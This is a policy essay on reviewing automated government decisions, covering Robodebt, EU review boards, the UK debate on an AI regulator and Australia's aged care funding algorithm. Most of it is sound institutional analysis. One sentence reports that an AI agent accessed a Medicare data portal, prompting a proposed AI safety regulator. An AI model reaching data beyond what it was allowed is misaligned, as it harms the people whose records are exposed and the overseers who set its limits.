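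A 2018 Australian tax case shows why the wording matters. A majority of the Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter, which appeared to forgive interest a taxpayer owed, was not a decision because no official had considered whether to forgive it. The taxpayer therefore could not rely on the letter.

A committee that reviews decisions after they are issued will often need a statutory power to reopen them, because an authority often cannot reopen a final decision without one. The 2026 edition of the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's note also tells officials who commission new laws to consider whether a person can take a substituted decision to merits review, in which a tribunal considers the case afresh. It tells them to consider, too, how substitution fits with any provision that requires an official to review a decision personally. A committee could not take over that official's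 job without a change in the law.

Without legislation, the regulator can have an advisory committee and an official who usually accepts its advice. This could work fairly well if the official had to give written reasons each time they rejected the advice. But the regulator could end the arrangement whenever it wanted.

### Three places to put the review

A legislature that wants a firmer arrangement can require a committee inside each regulator, create one central body, or give new duties to an existing body, such as an ombudsman.

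| | Inside each regulator | One central body | An existing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the benefit or licence well, the software perhaps less | Knows software well, each field less | Knows complaints and fair procedure, must hire testers |
| Independence | Weakest, since members judge colleagues | Strong towards agencies, less so towards whoever funds it | Often protected by law already |
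| Cost | Each regulator pays for its own testers | Shared testers, but a new institution | Lowest at the start |
| Duplicated jurisdiction | An extra stage before tribunal or court | Shares a boundary with every regulator | Few new boundaries, but old ones may blur |

The cost of separate committees compared with a central body depends mostly on agency size. If each of 23 agencies needs two software testers, however few claims it handles, that makes 46 posts, while a central body might manage with a dozen. Reviewing the contested files takes the same number of hours under either arrangement. A benefits agency with 4,000 contested decisions already needs the equivalent of five full-time reviewers, by the previous section's estimate, so adding two testers is tolerable. A small licensing regulator with 40 contested decisions needs only about 80 hours of review a year, so two testers would give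 it far more staff than it needs. The sensible arrangement is probably for large agencies to have their own committees and small ones to share.

A central body can also apply what it learns in one field to another. If its testers find that a benefits program treats a blank box as zero income, they can look for the same mistake in the student loans program. Separate committees would each have to discover it. But a central reviewer may not know that the tax records list widows' pensions under a different heading, and facts like this decide individual claims.

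An in-house committee adds a stage that can hurt the people it is meant to help. If a claimant has two months to go to court and the committee takes three, she may lose her right to sue. Legislation should pause the court deadline during the committee's review and specify whether claimants must use the committee before going to court. The extra stage also affects ombudsmen. Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman, for instance, normally cannot take up a complaint if the person could have appealed to a tribunal.

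An ombudsman seems best placed to take on the new work, since the office is independent, can demand documents and already knows what people complain about. But most ombudsmen can only make recommendations. An ombudsman with the power to overturn decisions would have to hear both sides, much as a court does, and could no longer act as an outside critic of how those decisions were reviewed. *New machinery of government*, a chapter on a report by the New South Wales Ombudsman, ends by asking whether automated tools call for rethinking legal frameworks as well as improving practice within them.

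### One refusal and five authorities in the EU

The Spanish widow's case shows how many bodies already oversee such decisions. Suppose that in 2028 the ministry replaces BOSCO with a model trained on old claims, and the new model wrongly refuses her the discount. Suppose also that the discount counts as an essential public benefit, which makes the model high-risk.

| Authority | What it examines | What it can do about the system | Can it grant her the discount? |
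|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | The ministry's use of her data | Order changes, or ban the processing | No |
| Market surveillance authority | Whether the model meets the AI Act | Require a fix, restrict or withdraw it | No |
| Fundamental rights body (Article 77) | Discrimination, or another right it protects | Obtain documents and ask for tests | Usually not |
| Ombudsman | Fair treatment by the ministry | Recommend | No |
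| Administrative court | Whether the refusal is lawful | Rule on it where her case depends on it | Sometimes, or it sends the claim back |

She might start with the data protection authority, which must tell her the progress or outcome of her complaint within three months. If the model used the wrong pension figure, the authority could order the ministry to correct it. It could also order the ministry to provide any human review that national law guarantees. But if the figures were right and the model's conclusion was bad, she might only be able to complain under data protection law about how the decision was made.

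Market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems nationally. Anyone may complain to one about an infringement, and the authority must take the complaint into account, but the complainant has no right to a ruling on her own claim. The authority could find that the model misreads widows' pensions, require the ministry and the developer to fix it, and close the case while the refusal of her claim remains in force.

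Under Article 77 of the Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation that the Act requires for a high-risk system. These include equality bodies, which deal with discrimination. If the documents don't show whether the model discriminates, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. This is useful in a case like the widow's, because one person's refusal cannot show that the model refuses widows more often than others. National law determines what the body can do if the tests find discrimination. Some equality bodies can support a claimant in court.

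So three authorities could ask the ministry for much the same records, and their demands might conflict. An equality body may want the ministry to record claimants' ethnic origin so that it can test for bias, while the data protection authority may want the ministry to hold less sensitive data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a competition authority examining data protection questions must cooperate with the data protection authorities and may not depart from their decisions. The same duty should guide the authorities here, though the court has not settled how it applies to the AI Act. In policing, migration and a few other fields, the Act reduces the overlap by giving market surveillance to data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies, but each country chooses which authority does this for benefits.

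Only the ministry or a court can undo her refusal, and a court does so one claimant at a time. Nobody outside the ministry has the job of finding the other people whom the model refused for the same reason, and this gap is more serious than the overlap. The real BOSCO probably falls outside the AI Act, so with that system she would also lose the market surveillance authority and the Article 77 powers.

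A committee in the ministry would fill that gap best if the other authorities could send it their findings. When the market surveillance authority found the pension fault, the committee could search the logs, reopen the affected claims and pay what the ministry owed. The data protection authority and the equality body would keep their powers, and any claimant could still go to court.

### When the regulator runs the software itself

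The ministry in this example does not enforce the AI Act, so it is separate from the authorities that supervise it. That may not always be true. Denmark, for example, named its Agency for Digital Government as a market surveillance authority, and the agency also runs digital services for the state, including the secure mailbox for official letters. The European Data Protection Supervisor is the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions and is itself one of them. If it used a high-risk system to sort job applications, the Act would provide no other authority to supervise it.

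The Act requires market surveillance authorities to act independently and impartially, but a rejected applicant's complaint would go to the organisation that had rejected her. She could still go to court, and a separate data protection authority would often oversee a national authority. But neither the court nor the data protection authority would routinely inspect the system before something went wrong.

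A country could avoid this by assigning oversight of each regulator's own systems to a different authority. If that is too complicated, the regulator could separate its investigators from the staff who use the software, as the FCA does with its enforcement staff and the RDC. An in-house review committee is most useful within a regulator, where outside supervision is weakest, but it is also most dependent there on the body it checks. Outside appointments and a remit set in legislation therefore matter more for a regulator's committee than for the ministry's.

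### How Robodebt got past the existing bodies

Australia had tribunals, an ombudsman and courts during Robodebt, one of the best-known failures of automation in government. Robodebt calculated welfare debts for more than 400,000 people from 2016 to 2019, according to *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026) by Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian parliament.

The scheme took people's annual income from tax records and, where it had no better information, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits. Her annual income was A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would calculate that she had earned an undeclared A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. She would then have to show that she did not owe the resulting debt, perhaps with payslips several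 years old.

Tribunal members began ruling in 2017 that averaging did not prove a debt. Each ruling helped one person, and the government neither appealed nor changed the program, so other people kept receiving the same demands. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, also investigated in 2017 and recommended fairer treatment and clearer letters, but did not stop the averaging. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. The government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019.

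Between them, these bodies saw both the individual cases and the system, but the tribunal could change only the cases and the Ombudsman could change neither. This is a better argument than any theoretical one for an oversight body that can change both. It also shows that such a body would fail if officials could withhold evidence from it.

### What became of the recommendations

Two of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations concern automation in general. Recommendation 17.1 asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services, and lists what should accompany automated decisions:

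- a clear path to review
- a plain-language explanation on the department's website
- rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine.

Recommendation 17.2 is that the government consider setting up a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical soundness, fairness, bias and ease of use. It does not include a power for the body to overturn decisions.

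The Australian Government accepted both recommendations, but they ask it only to "consider" acting. In November 2024, its *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed both as "Ongoing". The Attorney-General's Department published its consultation paper the same month and took comments until January 2025. The department put the framework first and said this work would inform the decision about an oversight body.

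Eighteen months later, the framework was still a plan. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, dated 20 July 2026 (Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026), commit the Attorney-General to developing rules for automated decisions in federal agencies. The announcement mentions no oversight body.

Meanwhile, automation has spread. An algorithm began setting older people's aged care funding in November 2025, and staff could not override it. In August 2026 parliament passed a bill changing the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* explains that the bill allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations", decisions that involve discretion or judgement. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) published academics' criticism that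 the bill also removed many of the usual protections for people affected by human decisions.

Systems that nobody has listed are also hard to oversee. iTnews reports that the federal information commissioner's office (OAIC) checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. Another nine referred to automation without confirming that they used it. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* recommends that agencies publish a list of the decisions they automate, with examples, and include simple calculators as well as AI. A narrower duty starts on 10 December 2026, when privacy policies will have to describe the kinds of decisions that computer programs make and the personal information they use, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use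 of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

A spokesperson for the Attorney-General told the Kyabram Free Press (*Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*) that the department was consulting widely to make the framework "appropriate, effective, and durable". With 46 existing provisions to reconcile, that is a fair reason for some delay, but it is less convincing when the government has meanwhile legislated for more automation in disability support.

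### Chaney's bill

Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. Other laws would still grant the power to automate decisions, and the Bill would add conditions on its use. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page from an open-source tracker of the Australian parliament, agencies would have to assess risks before automating, tell people about automated decisions and explain them. With some exceptions, they could not automate discretionary judgements. High-risk systems would need a way for a human to override them.

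Under the bill, the Commonwealth Ombudsman would provide oversight through reviews and audits. The Ombudsman would also oversee a public register of automated systems, according to Kyabram Free Press. Chaney's policy paper, on which the bill is based, proposes that a body independent of government check compliance with the whole framework, and suggests the Ombudsman could fill this role. It also says agencies should offer quick internal review of high-risk decisions, followed by review by an outsider who can make the decision again without the automated system.

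The bill divides the work of a full oversight body. Agency staff would override particular results, tribunals would hear appeals, and the Ombudsman would audit the systems. This avoids the delegation problem, because the agency remains the decision-maker. It also avoids the cost of a new institution. But the gap that Robodebt exposed would remain unless an audit that finds a faulty rule obliges the agency to reopen every case decided under it.

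The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt but lacked honest cooperation and any power to compel a change, so Chaney's argument that the scheme continued because there was no proper independent oversight is only partly right. The Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025) already advises agencies on good practice, but following it is voluntary. Legal duties would give the office firmer standards to audit against. Auditing well would also require money and technical staff, and Chaney acknowledges that the office's resources are limited.

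OPAX lists the bill as at its second reading in parliament, with no recorded votes. The government has a large majority in the lower house and, Kyabram Free Press reports, is unlikely to support the bill. It may more realistically serve as a draft for the Attorney-General to borrow from. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, groups representing older and disabled people call for access to a human reviewer, which will be hard to leave out of the official framework.

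Another regulator may be set up first. In November 2026 the government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. If the new regulator covers government systems, parliament will have to decide how it divides the work with the Ombudsman.

### Britain's argument over a single AI regulator

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, has proposed a central body with much stronger powers. Its inquiry lasted more than a year, took over 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, calls the law on AI "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but none coordinates the overall response, so a person may be harmed and find that no regulator can provide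 redress.

The committee agrees with the EU guidelines that a nominal human check is not enough, and wants stronger rules on automated decisions in UK data protection law. Its demands in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) include an AI Act of Parliament with prior approval for some high-risk systems, and a single independent regulator with a statutory basis. The regulator would receive people's concerns, monitor harms, set codes of practice and transparency requirements, and punish wrongdoing.

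Existing regulators are more doubtful. The committee heard from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Computer Weekly reports that they preferred a body to coordinate them over a single "super-regulator", and stressed that AI is a general-purpose technology. On this view, it would be odd for one regulator to cover every use of AI, from a mortgage refusal to a face match, when other regulators already know mortgages and policing.

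In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics in government, considered a single AI regulator and found that most contributors thought it impractical. Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI "regulatory assurance body"* quotes the committee's warning that a new regulator "would inevitably overlap" with those already responsible for AI in their own fields. The committee proposed instead that an existing advisory centre should look for gaps in regulation and advise the regulators. The centre never received the independent statutory footing the committee wanted.

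There is a strong case for sector regulators reviewing individual decisions. Someone who reviews a refused disability claim mainly needs to know what the claimant is entitled to, whatever technology produced the refusal. Claimants also should not have to identify the technology behind a refusal before they know where to complain. A new regulator would also add boundaries between remits unless it took powers away from existing regulators. If three regulators' remits all touch, adding a fourth that touches each of them increases the number of boundaries from three to six.

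Their case is weaker on the systems themselves. Computer Weekly notes that none of the three regulators can approve or refuse an AI product before release, and coordinating them would not give them that power. Several regulators may also oversee users of the same model without any of them having the staff to test it. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee, compared AI with medicines, which nobody would leave without a specialist regulator. The comparison works well for approving systems, but less well for reviewing individual decisions, because a medicines regulator does not check each doctor's prescriptions, and someone else has to deal with patients who are given the wrong drug.

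The Joint Committee's proposed regulator has the same limit, since none of its listed powers would let it reopen a benefit claim. A technical regulator that tested products and shared the results with sector regulators could answer much of the criticism from both sides, but authorities would still need their own reviewers for individual cases.

The government has so far preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. When peers debated an earlier bill on public-sector algorithms, the government argued that its data protection reforms and its existing standard for recording algorithmic tools already covered the concerns, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making*. It has not changed its approach since the Joint Committee reported. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline for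 a reply has passed with no commitments from the government, and that the group and others have written to the prime minister to complain.

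## What power to overturn a decision can mean

Tribunals cancelled individual Robodebt debts while the program kept producing new ones. A law that lets a committee "overturn" automated decisions could leave the same gap, because "overturn" can refer to several powers that help different people.

### One bad match and 301 refusals

Imagine a national authority that licenses security guards. Its program checks applicants against a register of convictions, but a faulty update has made it ignore first names. A woman with no record shares a surname and date of birth with a man convicted of assault, so the program refuses her a licence. Over 18 months it has refused 300 other people because of the same fault. She complains to the authority's review committee, which finds the mistake. The table shows what would happen under each power if it were the only one the committee had.

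| Power | What she obtains | What the other 300 obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Advise the authority | A licence, if the authority accepts the advice | Nothing, unless the authority looks for them |
| Require reasons | An explanation she can dispute | Nothing |
| Suspend the refusal | Nothing, as she had no licence to keep | Nothing |
| Remit the case | A new decision, after another wait | Nothing |
| Substitute a decision | A licence at once | Nothing |
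| Reopen similar past cases | A new decision, if the order includes her case | A new decision, without having to appeal |
| Stop the system | Nothing, as her refusal stands | Nothing, though later applicants escape the fault |

Substitution helps only one person in 301, although it looks like the strongest of these powers. It also requires the committee to know everything the licence depends on. The program stopped at the conviction, so perhaps nobody has checked whether the woman finished her training course. If so, remittal is the better choice, provided the authority must accept the committee's finding about the match and decide by a fixed date. Otherwise her application could go to the back of the queue and be refused again.

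Reopening helps by far the most people, and the committee need not decide their cases itself. It can order staff to search the logs for refusals in which the first names differ and to decide those applications again. At ten minutes a file, the 300 cases would take staff 50 hours, while a three-member panel that spent a combined two hours on each would need 600. Not all 300 applicants would get licences, since some may have convictions of their own.

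An order to stop the program protects people who have not yet applied, but it can create a large backlog. If the authority receives 1,000 applications a week, each week of the shutdown leaves another 1,000 people waiting, most of whom the program would have approved correctly. The committee could instead let the program keep approving people and send every supposed match to an official, much as Finnish Customs reserves most refusals for its staff.

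A power to require reasons helps only if the reasons are specific. An applicant who is told "you did not meet the character requirement" learns almost nothing, but if she is told "you have a 2019 conviction for assault", she knows exactly what to dispute.

### Expert boards inside EU agencies

The boards of appeal in EU agencies are the best established precedents for expert review attached to an authority. The Court of Justice of the European Union described their common features in a 2023 judgment. The boards belong to their agencies but have some independence from them, hear both sides, and include technical experts as well as lawyers. They exist to give people a quick, accessible and inexpensive remedy.

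Legislators did not design these boards for automated decisions. The rules on appeals do not cover testing a program or tracing other people affected by the same fault. But they show how differently two legislatures can define what a board may do, even within the EU.

Regulation (EU) 2017/1001, the founding regulation of the EU trade mark office EUIPO, lets the office's board of appeal use any power of the department that made the decision, or send the case back (European Union, 2025, consolidated text). The board of appeal at ACER, the agency through which national energy regulators cooperate, has less power. ACER's founding regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/942, lets the board only confirm a decision or send the case back (European Union, 2024, consolidated text).

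| | EUIPO (trade marks) | ACER (energy) |
|---|---|---|
| If the appeal succeeds | The board substitutes its own decision or remits | The board remits |
| Time to appeal | Two months, and four for the full grounds | Two months, grounds included |
| Time for the board to decide | No fixed limit | Four months |
| During the appeal | The decision has no effect | The decision applies unless the board suspends it |
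| Afterwards | The General Court can annul or alter the board's decision | The EU courts can annul the decision |

After a remittal, both agencies must follow the board's ruling, though EUIPO has to do so only while the facts stay the same. A board like EUIPO's would give the woman her licence, while one like ACER's would give her a binding finding but she would have to wait again. *Council Regulation (EC) No 2100/94* (1994) gives the board of the EU's plant variety office the same choice as EUIPO's board.

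ACER's board once had the wider power too. The 2009 regulation, quoted in *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona* (2022), let it "exercise any power" of the agency, but the 2019 regulation does not. There is a reasonable argument for the narrower power in energy, where a decision can involve policy choices that affect several countries. That argument doesn't apply to a mistaken name match, which involves no such choice.

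Boards in financial supervision have less power still. The European Central Bank (ECB) has a board that reviews its decisions about banks, and it describes the outcome of these reviews as a non-binding opinion. According to the ECB's *Administrative Board of Review*, the board has two months to give its opinion, after which the ECB can withdraw, amend or repeat the decision. Regulation (EU) 2024/1620 (European Union, 2024) creates a similar board for the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. Such boards have slightly more power than ETIAS's boards, which give advice, because the authority under review must at least decide the case again. But under such a board, the woman could wait two months for a favourable opinion and then receive the same refusal.

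### How wrong a decision must be

Even a board that can substitute its own decision may achieve little if its standard of review lets it correct only clear errors. Such a board asks whether a reasonable official could have refused the woman a licence on this file, whereas a board that decides afresh asks whether she should have one. In many systems the board does something in between, such as deciding questions of law afresh but deferring to the authority on matters of judgement.

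In the licensing case, a clear-error standard would do no harm if the register gave the convicted man's full name, because anyone could see the mistake. If the register gave only an initial, and the applicant had the same one, matching her to him would look reasonable and the refusal would stand.

The standard of review can greatly affect how many mistakes a committee corrects. Suppose a committee reviews 100 wrong refusals. It is almost certain of the mistake in 20, thinks a mistake more likely than not in another 45, and sees nothing wrong in 35. It corrects 65 if it decides afresh, but only 20 if it may correct only clear errors. The strict standard would also prevent some mistaken reversals of sound refusals, which is its purpose. Under either standard, the law would describe the committee as able to overturn decisions.

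ACER's board of appeal mistakenly treated its own powers as narrower than they were. Aquind, a company planning an electricity cable between Britain and France, wanted an exemption from EU market rules. The national regulators could not agree, so ACER decided the case and refused the exemption in June 2018. At that time the board could have granted the exemption itself, but it checked only for a manifest error of assessment and upheld the refusal that October.

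The General Court annulled the board's decision in November 2020, and the Court of Justice agreed in March 2023. Judges often limit their review of complex technical questions, but the Court of Justice held that this restraint did not suit a board with experience of the energy sector. If the board checked only for manifest errors and a court then reviewed the board just as lightly, the company would get a "limited review of a limited review", which would not protect its rights effectively. In another dispute about how intensively the board should review ACER's decisions, the General Court found a Polish gas operator's challenge manifestly well-founded (*Order of the General Court (Third Chamber)*, 2023).

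Aquind won this argument but did not get its exemption. According to a judgment of the General Court of the European Union, ACER's departments said in May 2020 that they could not see how they could replace the refusal with an approval. The board ruled again in June 2021, after Britain had left the EU, and Aquind challenged that ruling too. The General Court rejected the challenge in full in February 2023, in a case about ACER's competence after Brexit, according to the legal database Lexis+. Three weeks later, the Court of Justice confirmed that the original review had been inadequate.

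A strict standard is especially limiting when the decision comes from a statistical model. If a model gives someone a 70% chance of reoffending, it is hard to prove that the figure is clearly wrong for that person. A threshold such as "clearly incorrect", the phrase at issue in Australian aged care, could therefore allow reviewers to correct very few decisions. If a committee deferred to the program and a court then deferred to the committee, the problem in Aquind would recur, with software making the original decision.

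### Deadlines, evidence and proof

Short deadlines disadvantage people who do not know that anything went wrong. If the woman won her case five months after her refusal, most of the other 300 would already have missed a two-month limit. ACER's *Practice directions* (2019) rule out any extension. The European Union's trade mark regulation allows a party that missed a deadline despite taking all due care to ask for its rights back within two months of the end of the obstacle that caused the delay, but no later than a year after the missed deadline. It is uncertain whether a hidden software fault would count as such an obstacle. It would be simpler to count the time limit from when the authority tells people about the fault.

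EUIPO must also revoke a decision within a year if the decision contains an obvious error that EUIPO made, even if nobody has appealed. This comes close to a duty to reopen similar cases. With 300 refusals spread evenly over 18 months, a one-year limit would exclude about 100 people. A time limit makes sense for trade marks because other businesses may rely on what the register shows. Nobody relies on a guard's refusal in the same way, so the limit could be much longer.

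The rules on whether a decision takes effect during an appeal also need adapting. At the plant variety office, *Decisions subject to appeal* (2008) provides a middle course between the two agencies in the table. Appealing most decisions suspends them, but the office can order otherwise. Suspension would let an existing guard keep working while she contested a refusal to renew her licence. A new applicant would need something more, such as a provisional licence. Automatic suspension would also let a guard with a real conviction for violence keep working, so there should be exceptions. The committee should decide when they apply, because the authority would be relying on the match in dispute.

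Suppose the woman then obtains a police certificate showing that she has no convictions. A committee that could consider only the original file would have to ignore the certificate, and might conclude that the refusal was reasonable at the time. EUIPO may disregard late evidence, which discourages companies from withholding it for tactical reasons. The same rule would be harsh on someone who learned only from the refusal what had counted against her.

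The burden of proof decides cases in which the evidence is evenly balanced. The woman might need access to a stranger's criminal record to prove that the conviction belonged to someone else. The authority has the register and the logs, so it should have to show that the match is right, but it can reasonably ask her to prove that she finished her training. EUIPO generally has to examine the facts itself, although in a dispute over an earlier trade mark it considers only what the parties supply. Robodebt instead put the burden on people, who had to disprove debts that the program had estimated. Adding a clear-error standard to that burden would be even worse, because any doubt would count against the applicant twice.

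### The case against a broad override

A committee that can set aside any output for any reason may make decisions worse. Two panels could treat identical applicants differently, and a member could do a favour for a friend's security firm. The EDPS quotes a warning that, when people and software decide together, "human bias undermines algorithmic consistency". Letting reviewers replace the program's decisions will also tend to add mistakes if the program is right more often than they are.

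The size of that effect depends on which cases the reviewers see. The single reviewer in the earlier calculations catches 60% of wrong decisions and objects to 10% of sound ones. If that reviewer could replace any of 10,000 decisions, 5% of which were wrong, they would correct 300 wrong decisions and overturn 950 sound ones, raising the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 1,150. Among 4,000 contested decisions, 30% of which were wrong, the same reviewer would correct 720 and overturn 280 sound ones, reducing the number of wrong decisions from 1,200 to 760.

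If *p* is the share of decisions that are wrong, this reviewer does more good than harm when 0.6*p* is greater than 0.1(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above one in seven, or about 14%. The calculation assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally serious and that the reviewer performs equally well on both sets of cases. It still supports giving a committee a broad override on appeals, where the applicant can also supply new facts, but not on a random sample of the program's decisions, where an objection should lead to a second review.

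The risk that panels will rule inconsistently is a weaker objection than it seems, because consistent decisions can still be wrong. The licensing program treated all 301 people alike and wronged all of them. Panels can become more consistent by keeping a record of earlier rulings and explaining departures from them. Written reasons also make favouritism riskier, because an auditor can see when a member has waived the training requirement for three applicants from the same firm.

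But a duty to give reasons can discourage reviewers from overriding decisions. Polish job counsellors had to type a justification when they changed a jobseeker's profile but not when they accepted it, and they changed very few. A committee should therefore give reasons for upholding a decision too. At ten minutes each, writing reasons for 4,000 cases would take about 667 hours, which is a lot of time but probably justified for decisions about people's livelihoods.

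Another safeguard is to allow corrections only in the applicant's favour. People can then appeal without fearing a worse result, and the worst a hostile panel can do is leave the refusal in place. EUIPO has a limited version of this. When the appellant is the only party, the department that made the decision can accept the appeal and correct its own mistake within a month, before the board sees the case. It can't do this when another party is involved, because a correction that favours one could harm the other.

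The same concern applies to licences that protect the public. If the committee wrongly clears a violent applicant, it puts the people he guards at risk. A rule that lets the committee overturn only refusals also leaves wrongly granted licences in place, so the authority would need separate checks to find them.

Perhaps the most useful limit is on the grounds for an override. The law could let the committee intervene freely when the program used a wrong fact, missed a relevant one or misapplied a rule, but require much stronger evidence when a member simply predicts a different outcome from the same information. The committee could then easily set aside a conviction that belonged to someone else, but could not license an applicant merely because she seemed trustworthy at the hearing. This keeps most of the benefit of human review while leaving prediction largely to the program, which may be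 better at it.

### Why courts must remain available

A committee inside an authority cannot be the final judge of its own powers, however wide they are. ACER's board misunderstood how closely it had to examine the agency's decisions, and a court had to correct it. The board must act independently, but ACER's *Board of Appeal* describes it as part of the agency, with members who serve renewable five-year terms. A person whose rights are at stake needs access to judges who are fully independent of the authority, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a court hearing to anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated.

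Expertise does not prevent legal mistakes either. In 2020 ACER decided how countries should share certain costs of congestion on the electricity network, and its board upheld the decision the next year. Agence Europe's *General Court interprets EU rules on allocation of cross-border costs* reports that the General Court annulled the board's ruling after national regulators and network operators challenged it.

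Some disputes may also fall outside a committee's remit. Burelli (2026), in *Judicial Protection in the EU Energy Market*, analyses two General Court judgments from June 2025 which held that only the courts, and not ACER's board, could review ACER's general rules. She argues that this leaves procedural gaps and burdens private parties. The security guards could face the same problem if the authority adopted a formal rule that a surname and date of birth were enough for a match. A committee limited to individual decisions could keep correcting refusals, but only a court could strike down the rule.

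Courts are a slow substitute for a good committee, though. Aquind waited more than four years for a final ruling on how its first appeal should have worked. Someone who needs a licence to take a job needs an answer much sooner.

The law can therefore sensibly require people to try the committee first, as ACER's regulation does. Under EUIPO's rules, the two months for a court action begin only when the board notifies its decision. With a similar rule, the woman could ask the committee to correct the match and still have two full months to sue if it refused.

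## Australia's aged care algorithm and the loss of human override

Support at Home, Australia's government-funded home care program for older people, began on 1 November 2025. A trained assessor collects the facts about each applicant, but an algorithm sets the level of ongoing funding, and neither the assessor nor the official who signs the decision can change it. Applicants who think their level is wrong must ask for a review afterwards. The program is therefore a large test of whether second-degree oversight can replace first-degree oversight. Within 13 months, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and a Senate committee had both called for a law to restore human power to change the result.

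### From an assessor's answers to a funding level

The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. The assessor visits or telephones the applicant and enters answers about health, mobility and circumstances, using one or more of 11 clinically validated tests where needed. A complex assessment can take up to three hours, and assessors do about 24% of them by phone, according to officials' evidence to a Senate hearing in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?*

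The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, describes three layers in the calculation. The first identifies what the person can do, the second assesses how well existing help meets their needs, and the third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help. The result is a level of Support at Home, a place in a separate home support program, or a finding that the person is ineligible for ongoing help. The department's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) lists eight ongoing Support at Home levels. A second algorithm sets the person's priority.

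*Aged care single assessment system*, a report by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), describes a "rules-based algorithm". This is only partly right, because the algorithm's third layer consists of regression equations, formulas whose weights come from data. The department built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments from a 2023 trial.

The algorithm uses only structured answers. Suppose an assessor types into a free-text box that a woman's daughter, who does all her shopping and cooking, is about to move abroad. If no structured question captures this, the woman gets the same funding as if her daughter were staying. Officials told the hearing that the free text still mattered because it helps the assessor write a support plan, but the plan has to work within the funding the algorithm has already set. Polish job counsellors had a similar problem when their list of answers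 did not include homelessness, although they could change the final profile.

### Who formally decides

Under the Aged Care Act 2024, an official called an assessment delegate is formally responsible for approving access to services and then deciding the level. The delegate must follow criteria in the rules made under the Act, and the department interprets those rules as prohibiting any ongoing level that differs from the algorithm's.

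Independent senator David Pocock asked at the hearing what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that the delegate checked that the assessor had filled in the tool properly. She described the assessor's decision as running the algorithm and confirming that the answers accurately represented the person.

That check is useful, but it covers only the inputs. Baum and Laux would probably call the delegate's role constitutive, because no level takes effect without a delegate's approval. However, the delegate has only one level to approve. Under the EU guidelines on Article 22, this would probably still be a solely automated decision, because nobody involved has the authority to change it.

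### How the override disappeared

Assessors could override the tool's result in a small 2022 trial, in which actors played the older people, and the department promised in early guidance that assessors would keep this power. Lynda Henderson, a member of the working group that helped design the tool, said the group had intended it to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments. She described her reaction to the final version as "fury", according to HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026).

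Officials told the Senate that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024-25 budget. The change took effect when Support at Home began. Many assessors probably learned of it at the last moment. The department planned to issue a revised manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the program began, and prepared talking points for calls to the organisations that employ assessors. The talking points presented the change as a clarification, but officials were blunter in a question they drafted for the same briefing, writing "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

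The override button stayed in the software for a few purposes, such as recommending end-of-life care or a move to a care home. Assessors had to give a reason each time they used it. The department planned to monitor its use and, as part of managing the contract, to raise any use outside the guidance with the assessor's employer. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first.

The evidence for removing human judgement was thin. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the 2023 trial data for the department, advised that it was prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it determine funding. It also said its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Nobody had trialled the algorithm in its final form, according to later evidence in Senate hearings reported in HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care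 assessors the power to overrule the algorithm* (2026). The 22,000 trial assessments the department cites are consistent with this, because they supplied data for building the algorithm and so took place before the final version existed.

### Consistency and its critics

The government mainly argues that human discretion was unfair. Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told the Senate that people with similar needs had received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Between 20% and 25% of packages approved in 2024-25 were at the highest of the old levels, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Differences in age and health might explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

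The argument against allowing overrides is stronger than critics usually admit. When money is limited, a generous assessor in one town leaves less for people in another. An override could bring back some of the old variation, especially if assessors found it hard to refuse a sympathetic client.

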